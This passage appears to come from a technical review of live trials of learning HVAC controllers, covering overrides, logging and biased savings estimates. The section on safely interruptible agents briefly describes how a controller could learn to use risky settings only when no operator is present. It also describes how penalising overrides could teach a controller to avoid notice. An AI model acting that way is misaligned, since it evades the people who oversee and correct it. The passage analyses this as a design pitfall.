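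The relays that moved the valves communicated by Wi-Fi, and their metal enclosures weakened the signal. If a relay was offline when a command arrived, its valve could stay in the old position until the next decision half an hour later. A frozen policy would lose that half hour, but a policy that kept learning could also learn a false link between the missed command and the temperature change that followed. Occupants also complicated the trial by repeatedly adjusting their thermostats when the slow floor heating didn't respond at once.

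### Moving a policy from one office to another

A controller that kept learning also ran in the Swiss research building. In *A scalable approach for real-world implementation of deep reinforcement learning controllers*, Coraci, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) used real rooms to test the kind of transfer that Coraci had earlier studied in simulated buildings. This time the ceiling pipes carried warm water. The policy was trained in a digital twin of the first office, then ran the real one for nine days in March 2024 while still learning. In April it moved to the office next door, where it ran for just over three weeks.

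To move the controller to the second office, Coraci and colleagues copied the neural networks' weights and filled the learner's memory with two weeks of data recorded there under rule-based control. The policy then kept learning from this memory as its own results were added. They call the use of the old data imitation learning, but like Solinas and colleagues' method, it doesn't penalise the policy for departing from the rules.

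To keep the learning cautious, the researchers halved the learning rate, reduced the initial randomness of the actions, and updated the policy once a day with five training steps. That came to about 120 steps over the whole run, compared with up to 10,000 in one night for the hotel controller. The policy was probably still close to the one from the first office when the trial ended, so its performance is better evidence of how well that policy transferred than of what the controller learned in the new room.

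The results for the second office are:

| Controller | Heating per day | Average size of a temperature violation |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 3.55 kWh | 0.37°C |
| PI controller with the lowest energy use | 2.98 kWh | 0.39°C |
| Learning without pre-training | 3.94 kWh | 0.57°C |
| Transferred policy | 2.81 kWh | 0.25°C |

The transferred policy used 21% less energy than the existing rules and 6% less than the lowest-energy PI controller. But only the transferred policy ran in the real office in April, so Coraci and colleagues made the comparison in a digital twin, where they simulated the other controllers and replayed the transferred policy's actual commands.

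The twin's temperatures typically differed from the real ones by 0.92°C, which is more than any difference in the last column, so the evidence for a comfort advantage is weak. The twin's energy figures were off by about 10%, so the saving over the existing rules is more credible than the saving over the PI controller.

The weather was also mild, so the heating stayed off from the third day to the seventh. Coraci and colleagues excluded two later days because the warmth had switched the ceiling from heating to cooling.

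Database connection problems limited the run in the first office to nine days. The second office had no connection losses, so the fallback never had to handle one. For these trials, the team split the software into a control program and a communication program, so that communication would continue if the control program crashed. The split carries the same risk as VOLTTRON's heartbeat signal, which can continue after the policy has stopped.

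### A cold start in an Indiana house

Gnu-RL, a 2019 design, needs no simulator. It learns to imitate an existing controller from that controller's log, then keeps adapting once it takes over. Its developers tested it in a commercial building. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues planned to use it in an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana, but found it unworkable there and built a modified version (*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, 2025).

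The house dates from the 1920s and has a heat pump with an electric backup heater. The modified controller, Ibex-RL, trained on one month of hourly data from November 2023 and ran from January 23 to February 23, 2025. Every hour, it planned the next 24 hours and sent a new setpoint to the thermostat.

For each hour of the plan, Ibex-RL counts a cost of

½ × O × (T − T_target)² + ½ × R × u²

where T is the indoor temperature, u the heating power, and O and R are weights. (The backup heater has its own R.) It then chooses the plan with the lowest total cost. In ordinary model predictive control, engineers set the weights. Ibex-RL learns them, together with the constants of a simple model of the house, by adjusting them until its plans match what the old controller did.

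Imitation left O close to zero, so Ibex-RL saw almost no cost in a cold house. Suppose an extra kilowatt would bring the house from 2°C below the target to exactly on it, and R is 0.5. The extra heating costs 0.25. If O is 0.01, the warmer room is worth only 0.02, so the plan leaves the house cold. If O is 1, the warmer room is worth 2, and the plan heats it. (These numbers are invented.)

Ibex-RL kept the house quite cold on its first day, and the occupants reported discomfort on the second. It updated every two hours on the first day, and O rose quickly to about 1. Live learning thus corrected a mistake made in offline training. A fixed limit stopped Ibex-RL from choosing a setpoint below 17°C, which kept the mistake from becoming worse. Mulayim and colleagues don't report how often the limit took effect.

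The occupants reported discomfort twice more in mid-February. Both times the house was at 18°C, the temperature they had asked for at that hour, so a count of violations would not have included either occasion.

### How much of the saving was a colder house

Mulayim and colleagues had already tested a conventional predictive controller in the same house in early 2023, on days interleaved with a baseline in which the setpoint followed the occupants' preferences:

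| | Baseline | Predictive control | Ibex-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Predicted percentage of people dissatisfied | 7% | 10% | 14% |
| Saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18% (4–31%) | 21% (3–38%) |
| Saving, adjusted for indoor temperature too | – | 11% (7–15%) | 8% (4–12%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Ibex-RL appears to save slightly more until the comparison accounts for the colder house, which makes its estimated saving less than half as large. Neither adjustment shows a statistically significant difference between the two controllers. The baseline also comes from two years before Ibex-RL's trial, so changes in the house or its occupants' habits could have affected the result.

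The 8% saving is a better measure than the 21% of how much more efficiently Ibex-RL ran the heating, because the 21% includes savings from keeping the house cooler. An owner who is happy with a cooler house can still count the full 21%.

### Learning from commands that the house didn't carry out

Ibex-RL planned heating power, but the thermostat accepted only temperature setpoints in half-degree steps. The software therefore sent the next planned temperature, rounded to the nearest step, and relied on the heat pump to reach it. The thermostat also used its own sensor, while Ibex-RL measured the temperature in the return air duct. The thermostat's reading often reached the setpoint early and the heating switched off, so the house received less heat than planned.

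This made the training data misleading. By the end of the month, Ibex-RL's model implied that sunshine cooled the house. Mulayim and colleagues suggest two reasons why the model's constants drifted to implausible values: the gap between planned and actual heating, and the little variation in the data, since Ibex-RL never explored on purpose and its original log contained mostly constant setpoints.

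They recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat and discarding any row in which the command didn't arrive. This would catch a lost command, but not a thermostat that accepts the setpoint and then stops heating early. To handle that case, the learner needs the measured heating power as its action, or a model of the thermostat.

The trial lost about seven days of operation in total because external services and sensors failed five times. Each failure took between half a day and two days of work to fix. Mulayim and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in a commercial test building, where many of the controllers' failures were also due more to communication errors than to the algorithms.

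Mulayim and colleagues estimate, however, that installing Ibex-RL in another house would take six working days, compared with nine for their predictive controller. They point out that even one day of an engineer's time could cost as much as a typical home would save in several years.

### What exploration cost

Exploration was shortest in Lazic and colleagues' 2018 experiment at Google, where three hours of random settings proved more useful than a week of ordinary logs. BCOOLER explored in 5% of its decisions, or about 54 hours over 45 days. Its reported savings of 9% and 13% already account for any energy wasted by exploring, so the waste can't have been very large.

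Coraci and colleagues' policy explored through small random changes to its actions, but they don't separately measure how much this worsened performance. Their twin does provide an estimate of the effect of starting without pre-training, as the untrained learner used 40% more energy there than the transferred policy and its average violation was more than twice as large.

The Indiana trial shows that avoiding exploration also has a drawback. Ibex-RL never tried a setpoint just to collect data, and its model of the house became less realistic as a result. The house was cold on the first day because the controller was following the plan its model wrongly predicted would be best, rather than exploring.

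At the other extreme, Mulayim and colleagues list a 2016 trial in a Belgian test room where the controller started untrained and learned for 15 days before a three-day test. That may be acceptable in a laboratory, but people in most offices would not tolerate it.

A few hours of random settings within fixed limits therefore seem to be the most worthwhile option. Engineers can choose a mild day, tell the operators in advance and watch the building throughout. In a building that responds slowly, the experiment would need longer than Google's three hours, because each setting takes longer to have an effect.

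### Whether continued learning brought a gain

The clearest benefit of learning live was that Ibex-RL corrected its weight on comfort within about a day. A frozen version would have kept the house cold until someone intervened. But a better check before the trial, such as simulating one winter day with the learned weights, could have prevented the problem.

There is only weak evidence that continued learning helped after the first few days. Ibex-RL's constants were still drifting when its trial ended, and the predictive controller, with its fixed model of the house, saved about as much energy. Coraci and colleagues' policy hardly had time to change. BCOOLER's savings grew during its trials, but software repairs and cooler weather may explain the increase. None of these trials compared a learning controller with a frozen copy of itself.

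The frozen policies did well without live learning, but engineers still had to retrain some of them. Silvestri and colleagues retrained theirs when the cooling water changed, and the Madrid team did the same when the sensors and humidity didn't match the simulation. Zhan and colleagues suggest collecting new data and retraining every few months. Never retraining would be risky, as Naug and colleagues' predictions for a campus building showed when a policy trained in warm weather was used in cold weather.

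For most buildings, a frozen policy with scheduled retraining is probably the better choice for now. It can adapt to gradual change, and engineers can test each new version before it takes over. Daily learning makes more sense where conditions change faster than people can retrain the policy, provided the software records which commands the equipment carried out.

A direct test would freeze a copy of the policy on the first day and then alternate daily between that copy and the version that keeps learning. If daily energy use varied by 8.6%, as at the hotel, and the days were independent, measuring the difference to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence would take about 63 days for each version, or four months in total.

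## What operators and occupants do with overrides, and what the controller learns from them

A controller that keeps learning in a live building learns from the operators' decisions as well as its own. Whether this helps depends on how often people step in, how long their changes last, and what the software records each time. Most reports on the trials above omit the number of overrides. The best evidence comes from ordinary buildings and homes, where people mostly override schedules and fixed rules rather than learned policies.

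### Overrides that stay in place

An engineer at Cx Associates (2014) visited a chiller plant that had once used less than 0.5 kW per ton of cooling and found that it was no longer that efficient. During the cooling season, an operator had responded to some problem by switching a variable-speed drive from "Auto" to "Hand", which made the motor run at a constant speed instead of the speed set by the BMS. The engineer thought the drive might have been left in Hand for months.

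Switching a motor to Hand is an override that never reaches the BACnet priority array. A learned controller could keep choosing speeds for that motor, and the BMS could keep logging them, with no effect on the plant. Cx Associates suggests an alarm for equipment running in Hand, which would also identify the rows a learning program should discard.

*Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software*, by Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues, describes a shorter case from field tests of software that finds control faults and corrects them with an operator's permission. In one test, someone overrode a chilled-water valve to a partly open position shortly after 2 p.m. The valve had been fully open and the supply air was still too warm, so the override, which the researchers may have staged, made the problem worse. An operator authorised its release at about 9 the next morning, some 19 hours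 later. Because a person has to approve the release, a bad override made in the afternoon can last all night.

Figures for whole portfolios come from companies that sell building software and services. KODE Labs reports that its software commonly finds hundreds or even thousands of active overrides across large retail portfolios, many of them weeks or months old and some with no recorded reason. These counts are hard to interpret without the number of shops, because a thousand overrides across a thousand shops would average one per shop.

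Utilivisor's *The Impact of Manual Overrides on System Efficiency* describes a power outage at a large campus that reset every system and cleared the forgotten overrides. Chiller load then fell by 6%, and consumption fell by 8% to 25% depending on the building, after adjustment for outdoor temperature and humidity. These figures are weak evidence of the overrides' effect, because the outage may have changed other things, such as equipment that stayed off afterwards.

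They still matter for judging AI trials, because 8% to 25% is as large as the savings reported for many learned controllers. If engineers clear old overrides while installing a new controller, a before-and-after comparison will include that saving in the controller's result. Alternating between the old and new controllers on different days avoids the problem, since both then run with the old overrides cleared.

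### What thermostat records show

Studies of homes have much larger samples. In a demand-response program, a utility raises the thermostat settings of many homes for a few hours when electricity is scarce, and residents can override the change. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021) covers 6,389 thermostats in North America in the summer of 2019. The average event began around 3 p.m. and lasted three hours. The override rate was 12.9%, and the utilities lost a similar share of the expected reduction in power because of overrides.

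Other samples give higher figures. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* found that users overrode 35% of events. In a Southern California program with 403 thermostats, *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* found that overrides halved the cooling savings but reduced the program's value for grid reliability by only 10%. Differences in weather, event length and the definition of an override probably explain much of the spread, so a building owner can't use any one of these rates as a forecast.

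Occupants override a setpoint change sooner when they want a larger correction. According to *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, which uses data from 27,764 thermostats, they make a 2°F correction about 30 minutes after the change on average, and an 8°F correction after about 15. Few homes warm by 8°F in 15 minutes, so some of these people were probably reacting to the displayed setting rather than the temperature.

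Overrides also depend on the occupants. In a sample of about 5,000 households, *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022) found that earlier overrides were a critical factor in predicting later ones. A controller that treats each override as a measure of discomfort will therefore be partly measuring habit.

In *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty explain that savings fade during a demand-response event because homes warm up to the new setpoint and because some people restore the old one. For one event in 2025, a utility in Sacramento grouped customers by how long they had kept saving in the past. Someone who had saved energy for only the first two hours of a three-hour event went into a two-hour group. This is a simple way to learn from people's responses without a model of comfort.

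Overrides can cancel the benefit of automation. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Tech, Dumb Humans*, offered free smart thermostats to a randomly chosen group from 1,379 Californian households and used the rest as a control group. They found no significant effect on energy use over 18 months and could rule out savings above 4.3% for electricity and 2.9% for gas. Residents scheduled sensible temperatures but often overrode them, usually with settings that used more energy.

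Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, found the opposite pattern. They encouraged randomly selected households to activate a feature that reduces air conditioning when electricity is most expensive. The feature made homes warmer than occupants preferred, mainly for those at home during the day, but households seldom overrode it. The two results are compatible if people tolerate a few warm hours that save them money more readily than a schedule that is wrong for them every day.

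Office workers have less direct control than people at home. Gunay, Shen and colleagues collected data from four large offices for *Modelling and analysis of unsolicited temperature setpoint change requests in office buildings*. Occupants could use a thermostat in only one of them. In the other three, someone had to complain before the setpoint changed. Where occupants have to complain, overrides are likely to come later and less often than in a home, because a person who is too hot can't change the setpoint directly.

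The most drastic override is to remove the controller. *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* (Henze, Kircher and Braun, 2024), which summarises a workshop of researchers and companies, reports that even a few complaints or one frustrated operator can end an advanced-control project. It also describes a less drastic outcome at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A predictive controller cut the energy use of rooftop units by about 40% over 31 test days, and the laboratory's engineers then wrote simpler schedules that imitated it and kept much of the saving.

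### How far data-centre operators would trust AI

Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, asked data-centre owners and operators which decisions they would let AI make, assuming it had trained adequately on historical data. Uptime is a research and advisory organisation for the industry. There were 630 answers in 2025 and 613 in 2026:

| Decision | 2025 | 2026 |
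|---|---|---|
| Analyse sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predict maintenance needs | 70% | 65% |
| Control equipment, for example its setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Change the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of those listed | 6% | 9% |

The fall from 35% to 31% could easily be chance, since random samples of this size would often differ by that much. Only about a third of operators would accept AI control of setpoints, even within ranges fixed in advance, and this low level is more informative than the change. Their caution seems reasonable, because a fixed rule's log shows little about new setpoints.

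The answers are opinions, and few of these organisations have used AI made for data centres. The survey didn't specify a type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suggest that news about consumer chatbots influenced the answers. An operator who distrusts chatbots might still accept a small policy that can move a setpoint by at most half a degree.

The share of operators who named a lower risk of human error as a benefit of AI also fell, from 51% to 40%, which is too large a drop to be chance. Data Centre Solutions' *Uptime publishes annual outage analysis report 2026* (2026) reports that failure to follow procedures is still the leading cause of outages involving human error, and that more automation can cause different kinds of problems. The CME outage in Aurora was a failure to follow procedures.

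### Why people step in too late, too often or not at all

An operator may miss a bad setpoint because so much other equipment needs attention. In *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings*, Crowe, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied fault reports from more than 60,000 pieces of equipment. On any given day, 40% of air handlers and 30% of the smaller units that supply individual zones had a reported fault. At those rates, a building with 20 air handlers and 300 zone units would have about 98 units with reported faults on any given day. Preliminary site checks suggested that the reports were generally accurate, so the operator can't dismiss them as false alarms.

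Warnings about the learned controller would add to this list. Suppose the controller makes 8,640 decisions a month, one of which is dangerous, and a warning system catches 90% of dangerous decisions but also flags 2% of harmless ones. The operator then gets about 173 false warnings a month and, on average, 0.9 real ones. An operator who investigates the first fifty and finds nothing will probably stop investigating them.

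Long periods without trouble can also lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Most research on this comes from aviation and medicine, so its strength among building operators is uncertain, but the conditions for it exist. The Google operators in Iowa tried recommendations they thought were wrong, and energy use fell. After a few such successes, operators have good reason to doubt their own judgment, even when the software is wrong.

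Poor explanations can lead operators to override good setpoints and accept bad ones. BCOOLER often saved energy by running the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could work less. An operator who sees only the faster tower fans may conclude that the controller is wasting energy and restore the old setpoint. An operator who sees only "47°F" on the screen cannot tell that the controller has no data about a conference at 14:30. The screen would be more helpful if it showed the predicted power, the predicted temperature of the warmest room, and the number of people assumed in the prediction.

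Often no operator is present to override the controller. An operator who works ten hours a day on weekdays is there for 50 of the week's 168 hours, or about 30%. Large data centres usually have staff at night, but more than half of the respondents in the Uptime survey had trouble finding qualified candidates. The Uptime Institute also warns that AI tools may hinder skill development. An operator who seldom runs the plant by hand may be slow to do so when the controller fails.

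Overrides are therefore best suited to problems that develop slowly during working hours.

### What European law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias.

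For a chiller controller, a stop button that leaves the last setpoint in the priority array would not clearly meet that standard.

Most building controllers probably fall outside the duty. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An office chiller isn't on that list. Data centres and district heating are closer to the listed uses, but the controller must also be a safety component. The Act's introductory text gives fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example, and a program that adjusts setpoints to save energy doesn't resemble those controls. However, the legal definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property, so a learned controller that alone decides when to start backup cooling for a data centre might qualify.

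The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for the listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2, 2027 at the latest, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An owner near the boundary can find the date that applies in the current text of the Act.

### Recording the command that the plant carried out

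Whatever the law requires, a controller that learns from live data needs an accurate record of each override. Suppose that at 14:05, with a conference under way, the controller proposes 48°F and the operator sets 44°F. Over the next hour the plant uses 185 kWh and the rooms stay comfortable. At 48°F it would have used 190 kWh, and the rooms would have become warm enough to add a comfort penalty of 40. (The numbers are invented, and one result replaces the old estimate completely, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

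| Setpoint | True value | Estimate before | Estimate after, if the log records 44°F | Estimate after, if the log records 48°F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44°F | −185 | −195 | −185 | −195 |
| 48°F | −230 | −190 | −190 | −185 |

If the log records the 44°F that the operator set, the controller raises its estimate of 44°F and proposes it at the next conference. If the log records the 48°F that the controller proposed, the controller raises its estimate of 48°F instead, even though 44°F produced the good result, and its preference for 48°F grows from 5 to 10 kWh. The rooms then overheat when a conference takes place with no operator on duty to override the 48°F.

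This mistake does the most damage where operators are most careful, because the more bad proposals they correct, the more often the log pairs a bad proposal with a good result.

It is easy to log the command the policy proposed as if the equipment had executed it, because the simplest program writes each row before the rate clamp, the BMS or the operator changes the command. A better log has separate columns for the proposed command, the executed command and the source of the executed command. Reading the command back from the equipment helps, as Mulayim and colleagues recommend, but a motor switched to Hand ignores that command, so the log needs the motor's measured speed.

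An override can also start partway through a logging interval. If the operator overrides the controller at 14:07, the row for 14:05 to 14:10 covers two minutes at 48°F and three at 44°F. The simplest fix is to drop that row.

### How interruptions affect what the controller learns

Even with accurate records, some learning algorithms change their behaviour because people interrupt them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) analyses this effect. In one example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside, and a person stops it from working outside when it rains. If the robot treats those interruptions as a drawback of going outside, it may learn to stay indoors even on days when the outdoor work is more valuable.

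Whether this happens depends on how the algorithm values the next state. An off-policy algorithm can learn about one policy from actions that another policy, or a person, chose. Q-learning is the standard example, with the target introduced earlier:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

An on-policy algorithm learns the value of whatever is actually in control. Sarsa, the standard example, uses

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

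where a′ is now the action that comes next, whoever chose it. If an operator chose it, the operator's decision becomes part of the estimate.

Suppose the controller chooses between 45°F and 46°F at 14:00. Operators dislike the warmer water, and half the time they respond to 46°F by setting 44°F at 14:05. Without discounting, the invented values are:

| Choice at 14:00 | Reward until 14:05 | Best value at 14:05 | Value if the operator steps in | Q-learning total | Sarsa total, on average |
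|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45°F | −15 | −177 | – | −192 | −192 |
| 46°F | −14 | −176 | −185 | −190 | −194.5 |

Q-learning selects 46°F because its target uses the best available action at 14:05, regardless of what the operator did. Sarsa selects 45°F because it averages −176 and −185. The plant would do better at 46°F without operator intervention, so Sarsa's result is biased as an estimate of the best uninterrupted policy.

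An owner might welcome that bias if the operators were right to object, but it depends on whether operators are watching. A Sarsa controller that knows the time of day could learn that warm water leads to interruptions at noon but not at 3 a.m., and use its riskiest settings only when nobody can correct them. If operators object for a good reason, putting that reason into the limits or the reward is safer because those apply at all hours.

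Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning can still learn the best uninterrupted policy. They also show how to repair Sarsa by computing its target with an action drawn from the learner's own policy instead of the one the person imposed. But the proof for Q-learning assumes a finite table of states and actions and requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, despite the interruptions. A neural network that controls a real plant meets neither condition, so recording the executed action, though necessary, is not enough to ensure that the controller learns correctly from overrides.

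The problem is milder for BCOOLER, whose targets are average power over the 15 minutes after each decision. If someone overrides the controller five minutes after a decision, the override affects most of that average. Engineers could drop the rows just before each override, but they would lose the examples in which a person saw something wrong.

### Proposals that nobody tests

An override protects the building by preventing the proposed action, but it also keeps the controller from learning what that action would have done. In the conference example, suppose the controller's first estimate for 48°F had been −180 instead of −190. With correct records, it learns that 44°F is worth −185, but its estimate for 48°F stays at −180. So it proposes 48°F again at the next conference, and the operator overrides it again.

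After fifty conferences, the log contains fifty results for 44°F and none for 48°F. The operator was right to override 48°F each time, but the controller has no data from which to learn that it was a mistake. Unnecessary overrides prevent learning in the same way. If operators always reject 46°F out of habit, the controller will never get data showing that it was harmless.

Cautious methods such as CQL help in the first case but make the second worse. As with any untried setpoint, the missing information has to come from a short supervised experiment, or from a physical model if the setting might be dangerous.

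### Corrections as demonstrations or penalties

An override also shows that a person who knows the building preferred 44°F to 48°F, which the energy meter doesn't record. One option is to treat the operator's choice as a demonstration and add an imitation term, like the one in TD3+BC, that pulls the learner's choice towards 44°F in that state. This can correct the mistake in the conference example without anyone trying 48°F.

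Forgotten overrides are a serious problem for this method. If the operator leaves the 44°F override in place for three weeks, the log gains 6,048 rows that look like demonstrations, but perhaps only the first dozen reflect a decision. Counting each override once, or using only its first hour, avoids most of the damage.

It can also be a mistake to treat an override as proof of the best setting. The operator judged 44°F better than 48°F, but 45°F might have been enough. A weaker rule requires only that the learner's estimated value for 44°F be higher than for 48°F, and lets it find the best setting from the measured results.

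The other option is to subtract a penalty whenever someone overrides a proposal. In the example, the controller values 48°F at −180 and 44°F at −185. The penalty on 48°F must exceed 5 to make the controller choose 44°F instead, so a penalty of 10 changes the decision and a penalty of 3 doesn't. If the penalty is too large, the controller may overcool the whole building to avoid overrides by one cautious operator.

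Penalizing overrides also rewards the controller for avoiding them, even when this doesn't reduce discomfort. For example, it could warm the water so gradually that nobody notices. Using overrides in this way deliberately gives up the indifference to interruption that Orseau and Armstrong wanted. It is safest to use executed commands to train the controller on how the plant responds, and to keep a separate record of overrides for learning what people want.

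### An experiment with simulated occupants

In *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, Liang, de Nijs and colleagues (2025) tested a controller that learns what is comfortable by treating overrides as penalties. Every 15 minutes it switches a home's heating or cooling on or off. Its inputs include the overrides from the past four hours, the weather, electricity prices and, in most versions, whether anyone is at home, but never a preferred temperature.

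The occupants were simulated. The times at which people were at home came from 30 days of records from a real household, and the weather and prices came from the Australian state of Victoria in May 2023, but a formula generated the overrides. If someone is at home and the controller's choice would not move the temperature towards 22°C, the chance of an override in that step is

((T − 22) / 3)²

up to a maximum of 1. At 20.5°C the chance is 25%, and at 19°C an override is certain. The override reverses the controller's choice for that step only. Its penalty grows with the number of other overrides in the previous four hours, and recent ones count most. By the published formula, an override after four quiet hours carries no such penalty.

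The controller trained on 23 days and ran on the other seven. Liang and colleagues compared it with rules that hold 22°C whenever someone is at home, and with an optimiser that knows the future weather, prices and occupancy:

| Controller | Occupied time outside 19–25°C | Average distance from 22°C |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from overrides | 10.24% | 1.82°C |
| Rules | 3.13% | 0.49°C |
| Optimiser with perfect forecasts | 0% | 1.60°C |

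Liang and colleagues report that their method cuts costs significantly while maintaining or improving comfort. The cost reduction is plausible, but the table doesn't support the comfort claim, because the learned controller left the comfort range more than three times as often as the rules. The table averages 25 runs of every version, including some that gave comfort little weight, so the best version probably did better. Part of the saving may come from letting the temperature drift further from 22°C, as in the Indiana house.

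A second test shows the danger of treating a lack of overrides as a sign of comfort. The controller trained with occupants who always responded to severe discomfort, then ran with occupants whose maximum chance of responding was set between 50% and 100%. As people responded less, the controller's total penalty fell slightly, because fewer overrides lowered the recorded discomfort even though the rooms were no better. In an office where complaining takes effort, the penalty would also fall as people gave up complaining.

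The learning algorithm, PPO, is on-policy and assigns each result to the controller's proposal, even when an occupant reversed that proposal. Liang and colleagues treat the occupants as part of the environment, so this isn't a recording error. The controller learns what happens when it proposes "off" in a home where people may switch the heating back on, which they would do 64% of the time at 19.6°C. If the same people are asleep, the heating stays off, and the value learned for "off" is wrong.

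Unlike real occupants, the simulated ones also never respond late, override in the wrong direction or forget to restore the automatic setting. The experiment shows that a controller can learn from corrections that are prompt, accurate and brief. The valve override that lasted 19 hours and the drive that may have stayed in Hand for months would be much harder to learn from.

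## How far the field evidence can be trusted

The live trials described so far each cover only a building or two, so any single result could be luck. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 peer-reviewed papers describing 154 tests in commercial buildings and 52 in homes. They left out theses and technical reports, and wrote to the researchers when a paper lacked details. Only 23 of the 206 tests used RL, so the review's averages mostly describe model predictive control. Measuring savings poses the same difficulties for both methods.

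Many of the tests were small. A quarter of the commercial tests took place in laboratories, and 71% covered only part of a building. Of the commercial tests with a known length, 46% lasted less than a week and 27% lasted a month or more. In 31% of the commercial tests, researchers compared the new controller with a simulation of the old one rather than with measurements of it. Only 9% of the papers gave a confidence interval for their savings.

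### Choices that raise the reported savings

Khabbazi and colleagues weighted each test by its length, so a year-long test counts as much as 52 one-week tests. In commercial buildings, reported energy savings averaged 27% in tests that controlled part of a building and 13% in tests that controlled the whole building, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain (p = 0.004). In homes, reported cost savings were 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones. Savings also tended to be higher when the baseline came from a simulation.

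A simulated baseline is risky because the model's errors are often as large as the 10% to 20% that a better controller might save. Researchers also have to tune the model by hand, and pressure to publish could lead them to settle unintentionally on a version that makes the old controller look wasteful. Khabbazi and colleagues don't accuse anyone of cheating.

Short tests can mislead because of the carryover that led Luo and colleagues to drop the hours after each handover: a new controller can use up stored heat that the old one later has to replace. Suppose a house stores 6 kWh per degree Celsius, needs 60 kWh of heat a day and ends the test 1°C cooler than it began. The borrowed heat is 5% of the total in a two-day test but only 0.3% in a month-long one. (These numbers are invented.)

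After Khabbazi and colleagues removed the tests with these problems, 53 remained, from 29% of the papers. The average saving was 15% for energy and 13% for cost in commercial buildings, and 22% for energy and 16% for cost in homes. Energy savings in individual tests ranged from −0.4% to 60%, so an owner can't treat the average as a forecast. The longest RL test ran for a year in a three-storey building in Nashville and saved 13% to 14%. But predictive control, tested for 108 to 170 days in an office, a courthouse, a hospital and a high school, saved at most 8.9%.

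These averages also need some caution because Khabbazi and colleagues excluded groups that had reported higher savings, which would lower the average even if the groups had differed only by chance. Still, each exclusion has a plausible reason. They have also run 21 field studies, so they had little to gain from casting doubt on such work.

### Heat from the room next door

*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) explains how a trial that controls only part of a building can overstate savings. Suppose a controller lets one office cool down in winter while the rest of the building stays at its normal temperature. Heat flows into the office from the surrounding rooms, which then need more heating. A trial that meters only the office counts the saving but not this extra heating. The same error occurs in summer, when a warmer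 office passes heat to its neighbours and they need more cooling.

The size of the error depends on conductance, the heat that flows for each degree of temperature difference. In Khabbazi and Kircher's example, the controlled zone is one corner of a small building. Its conductance is 45 W per °C to the outdoors and 90 W per °C to the rest of the building. If the controller keeps this zone 2°C cooler, then once temperatures settle:

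- the zone needs 2 × (45 + 90) = 270 W less heat
- the rest of the building needs 2 × 90 = 180 W more
- the building as a whole saves 2 × 45 = 90 W

Khabbazi and Kircher simulated a building over five cold days with changing electricity prices. Heating one zone cost $1.83 less, a saving of 18%, but heating the rest of the building cost $1.21 more. The building as a whole saved $0.62, or 1.5% of its total heating cost. A trial that measured only the one zone would report about three times the real saving.

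If the zone had no outside surfaces, the 45 W would be zero, and keeping the zone cooler would save the building no energy. The controller could still save money by storing heat in the zone when electricity was cheap.

Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates*, went on to simulate a two-storey house for a whole winter, with predictive control on the lower floor only:

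| Heating and electricity price | Reported saving | Real saving | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump, price varies by time of day | $103 | $62 | 65% |
| Heat pump, flat price | $83 | $29 | 185% |
| Electric resistance, price varies by time of day | $281 | $163 | 72% |
| Electric resistance, flat price | $230 | $79 | 190% |

The overestimate follows a simple formula:

overestimate = (G_next / G_out) / (1 + r)

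G_next is the conductance to the neighbouring zone and G_out is the conductance to the outdoors. The real saving comes partly from shifting heating to cheaper hours and partly from keeping the floor cooler, and r is the first part divided by the second. In this house, G_next / G_out is 1.9. With a flat price, r is almost zero, so the error is close to 190%. With the heat pump and a varying price, r is also about 1.9, which reduces the error to 65%. In all four cases the error was no larger than G_next / G_out, which engineers can estimate before a trial begins.

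Both papers rely on simulations in which the surfaces between zones conduct twice as much heat per square metre as the outside walls. Conductances are also hard to estimate in a real building, where air moving between zones would add to the heat exchange. Still, of the 80 commercial papers in the 2025 review, 46 controlled only part of a building, and none of those explicitly accounted for heat flowing between zones. That omission may explain much of the gap between 27% and 13%, although part-building tests could differ in other ways.

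BCOOLER controlled whole chiller plants and Ibex-RL controlled a whole house, so this error doesn't affect their savings. It could affect results from single offices, such as those in Switzerland.

### Weak baselines, mild weather and missing failures

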